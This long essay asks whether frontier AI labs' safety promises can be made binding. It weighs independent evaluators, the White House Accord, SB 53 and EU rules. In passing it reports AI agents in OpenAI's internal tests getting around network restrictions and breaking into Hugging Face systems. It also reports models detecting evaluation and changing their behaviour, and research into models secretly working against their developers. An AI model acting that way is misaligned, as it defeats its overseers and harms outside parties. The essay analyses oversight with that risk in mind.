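The difficulty is that a leader who has learned something and a leader who has been tempted will both say that the facts have changed. Often the new opinion is also the more profitable one, and the leader himself may not know how much the profit influenced him. A company can reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would justify dropping a promise, and letting someone else decide whether that evidence has arrived. The leader can then change his mind freely, but can't release himself from the promise just by doing so. (The labs have in fact weakened several promises, with varying explanations.)

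OpenAI's other founders worried that Musk's intentions might change, but even a leader whose intentions never change will eventually leave. A good founder may choose a good successor, but if he dies suddenly or loses a fight with investors, other people will choose his successor.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defence of the proposed United States constitution, Madison proposed a way to make good government depend less on who holds office. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they aren't, he wanted to give the people in each branch the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he argued. The motive had to come with the office, so that whoever held it, whatever his character, would want to defend its powers.

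Madison wanted the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. It seems fair to apply these conditions to companies, because he thought people use rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives" in private affairs as well as public ones. Directors the chief executive helped choose don't meet the first condition, and directors who would lose money by stopping a launch have a motive to allow it. Madison also worried that the holder of an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The power to fire a chief executive is similarly drastic, and a director with doubts about one test result may well hesitate to use it.

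### Premise 3: competition punishes the company that keeps its word alone

Toner and McCauley (2024), two former OpenAI directors, wrote *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* for The Economist six months after they voted to fire Altman. They had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for others, but their experience convinced them that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They argue that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, because its nonprofit board had the job of upholding its mission, yet "it didn't work." They conclude that governments must start building effective regulation now.

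Their argument depends on OpenAI having been the best case. It was one company, and the people who left it to found Anthropic built a different structure. Profit was also not the only problem, since Sutskever blamed the directors' haste and inexperience. OpenAI's history can't show whether a more experienced board would have lost to the same investors and employees.

Commercial incentives may also undermine good intentions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many potential harms from AI fall on people outside the company, and companies have less reason to pay for prevention when a harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A company that pays anyway has higher costs or releases products later than a rival that doesn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company may intend to put safety first but cannot credibly promise to without outside enforcement, because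 its shareholders may press it to cut corners.

The labs' founders seem to have worried about this too. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review survey of legal developments, describes them as skeptical of the profit motive. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance that motive.

Companies do sometimes hold back, however. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observed that voluntary pauses fail to materialise, but that is no longer true after the pauses and withheld releases of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a more cautious claim, finding only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long term. Competition makes promises harder to keep, but some companies will still keep them.

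A promise can also be conditional. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how future AI agents that run companies might commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without enough safeguards, as long as others do the same. Human executives could make that promise today. It would protect a careful company from being the only one to hold back, but each company would need to know whether the others were complying, and if one broke the promise, the rest would no longer be bound by it.

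Competition among labs is a weaker check than the rivalry between branches of government that Madison described. Rival labs have reasons to expose one another's failures, but they can't block one another's decisions as the branches can. OpenAI has no power to stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and its main way to respond is to release its own sooner.

Only governments can bind every company at once, but they also compete with each other. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states fear overregulating more than underregulating, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. A country that regulates alone may therefore lose ground to its rivals, much as a company might if it alone kept its word. The paper also argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. It is suspicious of the largest companies'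 requests for regulation, since friendly rules could raise costs for their smaller competitors.

### How a sincere promise stops being worth keeping

A promise can fail even if nobody lied when making it and nobody's values changed. This happens when the plan that was best when the promise was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Consider a chief executive who promises never to release a powerful model before outsiders have tested it. Let *m* be the worth she puts on keeping the promise, which includes her conscience and her concern for the people it protects. Let *g* be what she gains by breaking it, *p* the chance that someone penalises her for that, and *s* the size of the penalty. Keeping the promise is worth *m* to her. Breaking it is worth *g* minus the penalty she should expect on average, which is *p·s*. She therefore keeps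 the promise as long as

*m + p·s ≥ g*

With invented figures, in billions of dollars, of *m* = 2, *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, the left side comes to 2.1. If early release would gain her only half a billion dollars on the day she makes the promise, she would keep it even without any penalty, and she can sincerely tell an interviewer so. But she would break the promise once *g* passes 2.1.

Suppose the company grows until *g* is 20. She cares about the promise as much as before, but now she breaks it. To stop her, *p·s* would have to reach 18, 180 times its current value. That would take a penalty of 180 billion dollars if the chance of a penalty stayed at one in ten, or 18 billion if the penalty were certain. Secrecy therefore makes penalties much less effective, because it lowers the chance that a breach is discovered and penalised.

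Good intentions do matter in this model. A leader with *m* = 10 would hold out until the gain passed 10.1, and each extra billion of *m* replaces a billion in expected penalties. But *g* tends to grow with the company, and there is no particular reason for *m* to grow with it. Amodei would presumably dispute this. His view is that a lab in the lead can be more cautious. In the model, this means that the next billion matters less to a company that is safely ahead, so *g* shrinks as the leader sees it. The model can't be used to determine whether he is right.

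The model also shows why a promise is easier to keep when everyone has to keep it. Suppose 15 billion of the 20 billion is business that rivals would take while she waited for the testers. If a rule made every lab wait, she would gain only 5 billion by breaking her promise, and an expected penalty of 3 billion would be enough to stop her.

Anyone who can see that *g* will grow should trust her promise less as soon as she makes it. If she sees it too and wants to be believed, she has a reason to set up a penalty against herself early, while the promise still requires little sacrifice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes actors who bind themselves so that going back on their word is either impossible or harmful to them, and adds that this can backfire.

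### A leader who cannot be bought and a leader with a mission

Some people would not break a promise no matter how much they stood to gain. For a leader like that, *m* is infinite, so the inequality holds however large *g* becomes, and no penalty is needed to keep her honest. She is a real exception to the model's assumption that anyone would break a promise for a large enough gain.

She is hard to recognise. As long as *g* stays below 2.1, she behaves exactly like a leader whose *m* is 2, so the public can't tell them apart even after years of kept promises at low stakes. It finds out which one it has when *g* reaches 20, and by then it may be too late. She could also lose her job for being so firm, because investors who stand to gain 20 billion have good reason to seek a successor with a smaller *m*. Even this leader therefore needs some structure around her, if only to protect her from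 the investors. She also still decides what her promise means, and might sincerely believe that she had kept a promise of outside testing after letting testers in for an afternoon.

A leader who breaks a promise because she thinks the mission requires it is more worrying. Releasing a model early might earn her company only 1 billion, well below the 2.1 billion at which she would break her promise for money. But she is convinced that a careless rival will otherwise get there first, and she values the harm she would prevent at another 30 billion. As she sees it, *g* is 31. Her concern for the public now mostly gives her a reason to break the promise, and the more she cares, the stronger that reason gets. Stopping her would take an expected penalty of 29 billion, and even that might not work, because people who think they are preventing a catastrophe may accept being fined or fired.

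Hume thought that people in politics will go to greater lengths to serve a party than to serve themselves, and that the party's approval removes the shame that would normally restrain them. A lab full of people who believe in its mission could have the same effect on its chief executive. If so, a system designed to control knaves isn't cautious enough, because knaves stop breaking promises when they no longer benefit, while a believer may carry on.

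Altman's remark about accepting some bad things shows how concern for the public can count against caution. *'Freaking Insane'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he described this belief as one of the biggest differences between OpenAI and stricter AI safety advocates, and as part of the reason he has called for "lighter touch" regulation. He was not talking about breaking promises, but someone who thinks the benefits of AI are enormous will see any delay as a loss to the public, and will count avoiding that loss among a company's gains from not waiting.

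The believer might be right to break her promise. Some promises turn out to be foolish, and keeping one while a reckless rival wins could do more harm than breaking it. The inequality predicts when she will break her promise, not whether she should. The chance that she is right is a good reason to let someone else excuse her from the promise, but a poor reason to let her excuse herself, because she would feel just as certain if she were wrong. Her case also suggests that penalties are sometimes the wrong tool, since someone who can block the release in advance doesn't have to find a penalty large enough to outweigh her convictions.

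### Premise 4: unchecked power wrongs people even when its holder is kind

Suppose the public somehow knew that a lab's leader would never break a promise, had excellent judgement and would never leave. Premises 1 to 3 would then give people little reason to worry about her, but the philosopher Philip Pettit would still see something wrong.

Pettit has revived an idea of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". The Romans' example was a slave with a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him. Pettit also imagines a choice as a set of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his discretion. His modern example is a worker whose employer can fire him at will and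 who must depend on the employer's will "remaining a goodwill". He calls this relationship domination and thinks corporations can dominate people just as individuals can.

According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), a person suffers domination in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere with that choice more or less at will, whether or not the agent ever does. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as communicating, moving house or entering contracts, which people need to flourish in their society.

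In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies these ideas to the algorithms that run social media and online advertising. He argues that companies can use these algorithms to shape what people think and do, and even to influence elections, while users have almost no way to hold the companies accountable. A frontier lab has a similar power if millions of people rely on its chatbot for information, since it could slant the answers without their noticing. On Pettit's view, those people are less free even if the lab never slants an answer.

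Philosophers who think that only actual interference reduces freedom reject this. (Hamilton names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as defenders of non-interference.) They could argue that people lose almost nothing when a leader is able to interfere but almost certainly never will. On this view, unchecked power is bad because its holder might misuse it, and premises 1 to 3 already account for that risk. Republicans can reply that slavery seems wrong even when the master is certain to stay kind. That reply is convincing about slavery, where the master has power over nearly everything the slave does, but less convincing about a company that provides one of several chatbots.

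Domination also doesn't quite describe what many people fear most from the labs, which is that one will cause a catastrophe by accident. Pettit thinks of interference as something an agent does knowingly, so a lab that did this wouldn't have interfered with anyone in his sense. A republican might answer that the lab's leader knowingly chose to run the risk, and that the people exposed to it had no power to refuse. This answer extends Pettit's idea beyond his own examples but keeps the principle that one person shouldn't be able to make such a choice for everyone else.

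Pettit wrote his 2026 paper in response to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more obvious evil is subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. On Pettit's account, Kolodny believes this can happen only between individual people who have a genuine relationship and recognize the difference in power. A person who has never dealt with Altman isn't subordinate to him in this sense, and nobody can be subordinate to OpenAI. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but his theory gives most of the public a much weaker complaint against the labs than Pettit's does.

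Premise 4 is therefore the easiest of the four to reject, and the practical case for outside checks doesn't depend on it. But accepting it would change which checks are good enough. If risk is the only concern, it's enough for a wise and independent group of trustees to supervise the leader. For Pettit, replacing one kind master with five kind masters would not make anyone free, so the people the lab's decisions affect would need protection that doesn't depend on the trustees' good will either.

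Pettit thinks people need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He disagrees with Aronoff's view that only laws can protect people, because social norms and the prospect of being slighted or ostracised can sometimes keep the powerful from using their power. Lab leaders clearly care what people think of them. But Pettit requires this pressure to be clearly strong enough, and it can't restrain a leader much if she expects nobody outside the company to find out what she did.

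## What makes a promise binding

Public disapproval restrains a lab leader only if people find out what she did. The critics want binding constraints, and six tests help determine whether a promise, policy or law is binding.

### Six tests

1. The enforcer is independent of the leader.
2. The enforcer learns of breaches without the leader's help.
3. The enforcer has the authority to act on a breach.
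4. The leader cannot change the rule alone.
5. The sanction outweighs what the leader gains from the breach.
6. The enforcer can use its power without destroying what the rule protects.

Suppose a lab promises not to release any model until an outside biologist has checked whether it helps people make dangerous viruses. The biologist is honest and good at her job. If the chief executive decides each year whether to renew her contract, she has a reason to pass a borderline model. If she sees only the results he sends her, he can leave out the worrying ones. If she can only write to him, he can ignore her objections and release the model. If he can rewrite the promise, he can exempt "previews" and call the release a preview.

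The promise can also fail if the penalty is too small or too severe. A fine of a million dollars won't stop a launch worth a billion. If the biologist's only power is to close the whole company, and hospitals depend on its models, she will hesitate to use that power over one doubtful result, and the chief executive knows that. In either case, the arrangement could pass the other five tests and the company would still release the model.

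The tests are matters of degree, and no single body has to pass all of them. An evaluator who can publish findings but can't impose penalties may give a state prosecutor the evidence for a lawsuit. Someone who can block a release doesn't need the power to impose a large fine, because the leader gains nothing from a blocked release.

The table applies the tests to the main instruments now covering frontier labs, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. METR, in the fourth row, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

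| Instrument | Independent enforcer | Learns of breaches | Authority to act | Leader can't change the rule alone | Sanction outweighs gain | Usable without great damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Nothing to use |
| Company's own safety framework | No | No | Only the company's staff and directors | No | Rarely | Yes |
| White House Accord | Partly | Partly | Only the company's directors | No | No | Yes |
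| METR at Anthropic | Partly | Mostly | Only to publish | Doubtful | Rarely | Yes |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Partly | Partly | Only to publish | Doubtful | Rarely | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes, but not to block a release | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Mostly | Yes, including withdrawal of a model | Yes | Sometimes | Fines yes, withdrawal less easily |

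### Statements and safety frameworks

Only the public can enforce a promise made in a press statement, and it usually learns of a breach from the company or a leak. Consumer protection law can punish some false claims to customers, but a promise about the future is hard to prove false. A chief executive who breaks one can say, perhaps truthfully, that she meant it at the time.

A safety framework is better because it is more specific. If a company writes that it will not release a model with a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place, outsiders can compare its actions with that commitment, and an engineer who objects to a launch can cite it. But the company also interprets its own test results and can rewrite the framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object,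 demand a justification or impose consequences. It also cites METR's finding that the labs share no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still be less careful than a rival that broke a stricter one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

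Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check it, and an independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

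The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrower task than judging whether the controls are good enough. A company whose monitoring looks for very little could get an excellent report if that monitoring works as designed.

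The Accord also lacks a common, government-appointed auditor and a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. If an auditor finds a problem, only the company's own directors have a duty to insist on a repair, and the Accord sets no penalty for the company if they do nothing.

Still, the Accord lists steps that a law could require, and it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". All six companies have publicly said that outside assessment is worth having, which will make it awkward for them to call it unworkable later. But they could also cite the Accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. An early sign of whether a law will follow may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating group that Trump announced on 4 October. Its report on AI's risks and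 opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies joined a similar pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The call therefore adds signatures from other countries but is no more binding than the Accord.

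### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs have gone further than the Accord on one point, by committing to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Amodei made this commitment for Anthropic in September 2026, and that Altman did the same for OpenAI. These outsiders are called embedded evaluators because they work inside the company.

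The case for letting outside testers into AI companies is about timing. Testers used to get a model shortly before its public release, after most of the important decisions had been made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do damage while the company is using it internally, long before anyone outside has seen it. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and habits as much as on the model. Models can also sometimes tell they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative.

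The main example comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs that they deceive their developers, argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this. An outsider working at OpenAI in May with access to its systems might have caught it, though OpenAI's own staff had that access and took two months to understand how serious the problem was.

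On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It will show this information to evaluators, who will publish their evidence and conclusions. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

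These are good terms for finding things out. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR also states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic chose METR and must keep granting it access for this work to continue, which gives METR some reason to be tactful.

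Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic could in principle block publication of an unwelcome review of one of the gravest risks. Anthropic did let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access.

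OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.
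- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's conditions at OpenAI are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI selects the employees its team can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

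Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a manager skipped a safety test, and no document shows it, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That disclosure is useful, but readers still wouldn't know whether the missing information was trivial.

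Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but that the pilot falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged on 12 September. OpenAI's announcement refers to its commitments under the White House Accord but not to Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the Accord, and hopes it will lead to the access Altman pledged.

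If he is right about the terms, OpenAI has shown an easy way to change a promise without announcing it. A company that makes two promises about the same thing can keep the weaker one and say it kept its word. Nobody outside OpenAI has the standing to insist that it keep the stronger one.

None of the arrangements described here gives an evaluator the power to stop anything. Amodei has compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that an evaluator who can only publish is an auditor, and that bank supervision works because of three features that Anthropic's plan lacks. A bank can't punish its supervisor by withholding pay. The supervisor escalates through steps that everyone knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order. And the supervisor can ultimately intervene, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

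Their point about pay is weaker against METR, which takes none. The lack of power to act is still a serious gap, and they suggest filling it with a contract that gives the evaluator the right to halt a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. This would not require legislation, but a lab would have to sign away a power it now has, and so far neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it will.

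Publication alone puts some pressure on a lab. An alarming report from METR could worry customers, employees and investors, or prompt an investigation by an official with real powers. How much a lab fears this depends on what those people would do, and METR controls none of them.

### The planned Standards Authority

An industry body could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed one that Washington would back and the labs would fund. Labs would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and later they would have to pass the body's tests to sell in the American market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In June, Amodei had argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates American aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

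The plan has since lost its government component. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of a story in the technology publication The Information, the White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

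The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' plan on 15 September. The original story, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, describes a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by the start of December.

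Some of its planned functions would help. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Certification would limit a lab's freedom to pick a friendly evaluator, and shared guidance on the commitments would make it harder for each lab to interpret them in its own way. The planners had not settled whether the body would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the federal centre that already tests some of them. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first.

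Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that the labs first asked for federal oversight and now plan a body of their own, still modelled on FINRA. But FINRA gets much of its strength from the law. A federal agency supervises it, and most American stockbrokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, so a broker it expels usually goes out of business. An AI lab that left a purely voluntary body would lose a certificate and some goodwill. If the lab were about to gain billions by releasing a model early, that loss might not keep it in the body for long.

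### How a law turns a promise into a duty

California requires AI companies to keep promises that they write themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

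California law requires some AI companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "comply with" are important because a company that ignored its own framework used to break only a promise, made to nobody in particular. Now it also breaks the law, and California's attorney general can sue. The law makes whatever the company wrote enforceable, so the state didn't have to decide which tests a lab should run or how much danger is too much.

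The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, or about whether it is following its framework. This covers some of what executives tell the public, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can be up to one million dollars per violation.

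A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The chief executive can therefore drop a commitment, as long as she does so openly and the remaining framework covers the topics the statute lists. Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to make vaguer, weaker ones. A prosecutor could easily use "We will not release this model until two outside teams have tested it" against a company, but would find it much harder to use "we will apply appropriate safeguards," so a cautious company lawyer would recommend the second.

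An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied, reading the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI had written the framework and could make it clearer at any time, but it was accused of breaking the law, which is more serious for a company than being accused of letting people down.

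California gets its information mostly from the companies and their staff. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and much faster if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the office summaries of how it assessed the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, which partly answers the complaint in the 2024 open letter that whistleblower laws covered only illegal acts. The law does not require an outside audit, so the state may not learn of a breach that the company hides and no employee reports.

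The penalty looks small. In the earlier example, a chief executive who stood to gain 20 billion dollars from breaking her promise would have kept it only if she expected penalties of 18 billion. California would have to prove 18,000 violations at the maximum penalty to reach that sum. But a lawsuit also hurts in other ways, because state lawyers can demand documents and question executives under oath. The public learned much of what it knows about OpenAI's board from testimony under oath in Musk's case.

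ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. ITPro does not say which law the state is relying on, so it is unclear whether the case will test SB 53. Bonta's claims are also allegations that OpenAI can contest. Even so, an elected official took a frontier lab to court over its conduct without needing the company's permission, which nobody could have done under the White House Accord.

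New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has turned to audits in SB 315. The main weakness of California's law is that it depends on what companies disclose. Audits address this only if the auditor can see the important records and does not depend on the company for work.

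The European Union's AI Act differs more from these state laws because it imposes duties that the companies didn't write. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this directly. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

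A fine that grows with the company is more likely to keep pace with what the company could gain by breaking a rule. For a lab with a turnover of 100 billion dollars, the maximum would be 3 billion. That fine would have stopped the chief executive in the earlier example once a rule made all her rivals wait too, but only if she was certain the Commission would catch her and impose it in full. If she thought she had even a modest chance of escaping it, she would break the rule. The power to withdraw a model doesn't depend on that calculation, but the Commission may be reluctant to use it against a model that millions of Europeans rely on at work.

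Rost rates the EU's law as strained on accountability, partly because most member states set up their national authorities late. That criticism matters less for frontier labs, since the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. A more relevant worry is whether the Commission has enough people who understand the models, and whether it would act against an American company if the American government objected.

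### Other ways of judging a check

Three publications from 2026 set out their own criteria. These mostly agree with the six tests on independence, information and authority, and where they differ, they cover points that the six tests miss.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it "while intervention can still alter the outcome", with consequences for those people if they fail to. The requirement about timing is an improvement, because an enforcer could learn of every breach without the leader's help but too late, as OpenAI's engineers did between May and July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The comparison wouldn't prove that a model was safe, but it would give a warning if checking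 kept falling behind.

They also ask for a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An untested power, they write, "is a claim, not a fact", and by that standard most of the "yes" entries for authority in the table are still claims. Their ladder of small and large powers is also a good answer to the problem of the biologist who can only close the company, because a supervisor who can send a warning or delay one release doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic.

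Their request to the labs for now is much more modest. They ask each lab to publish who can stop what, and who can override them, and to leave contracts and laws for later. In support, they examine fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, and find that almost all began as one rule at one point. This is encouraging, but the sample probably leans towards success, because small first steps that led nowhere are much less likely to appear on a list of well-known institutions.

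Rost scores six existing or proposed arrangements, including medical device regulation and nuclear inspections, on legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether someone outside can correct or halt the system), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether decisions are made at the right level) and resilience. He rates voluntary commitments by frontier labs worst, as failing on four of the six criteria and strained on corrigibility and subsidiarity. American medical device regulation scores strong on accountability and corrigibility, since the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation.

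One person made all of these ratings, and Rost says other analysts could reasonably disagree. He also can't tell whether the labs' arrangements score badly because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. His statement that self-reporting is the labs' only accountability mechanism needs some revision now that METR works inside Anthropic. But his finding that no outside body could impose consequences under the voluntary commitments still holds.

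Rost's inclusion of non-domination, an idea from Pettit, matters more than the exact scores. A rule could pass all six tests and leave the public with no way to challenge it. For example, a federal agency with full access and the power to impose large fines could enforce a rule that the labs had drafted to suit themselves. The rule would be binding but might protect nobody. Rost also raises an information problem that better access can't solve. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even if an honest company showed an evaluator every file, both could be wrong about what the model would do.

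Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they say AI companies should create oversight bodies of their own. A company should not be able to take back the body's funding or change its standards for convenience. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for good cause. The body should have a duty to act, and it should publish its reasons and separate its binding decisions from its advice. The company should have to respond publicly to both.

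The six tests also leave out the duty to act. They check whether an enforcer has the power to act, but an enforcer who is friendly, tired or afraid of a fight can still fail to use it. It helps if the enforcer publishes its reasons, because outsiders can then see which problems it chose to ignore.

The Oversight Board's record is evidence that a company can bind itself to some extent. By its members' account, the Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and its orders to leave posts up or take them down have been binding on Meta. Meta adopted about 75 per cent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. But restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, so its obedience is weak evidence that it would accept an order to delay a product worth billions. An AI company that copied the Board's design would face orders of that kind fairly soon, and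 the design would then have to bind the company even when it badly wanted to disobey.

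## Whether a board can really fire the chief executive

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Most of the staff refused to accept the decision, and he had the job back within five days.

### Two readings of the same five days

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and that Altman had helped design this structure to keep commercial pressure away from decisions about powerful AI. No court overturned the dismissal, and no shareholder had the votes to reverse it.

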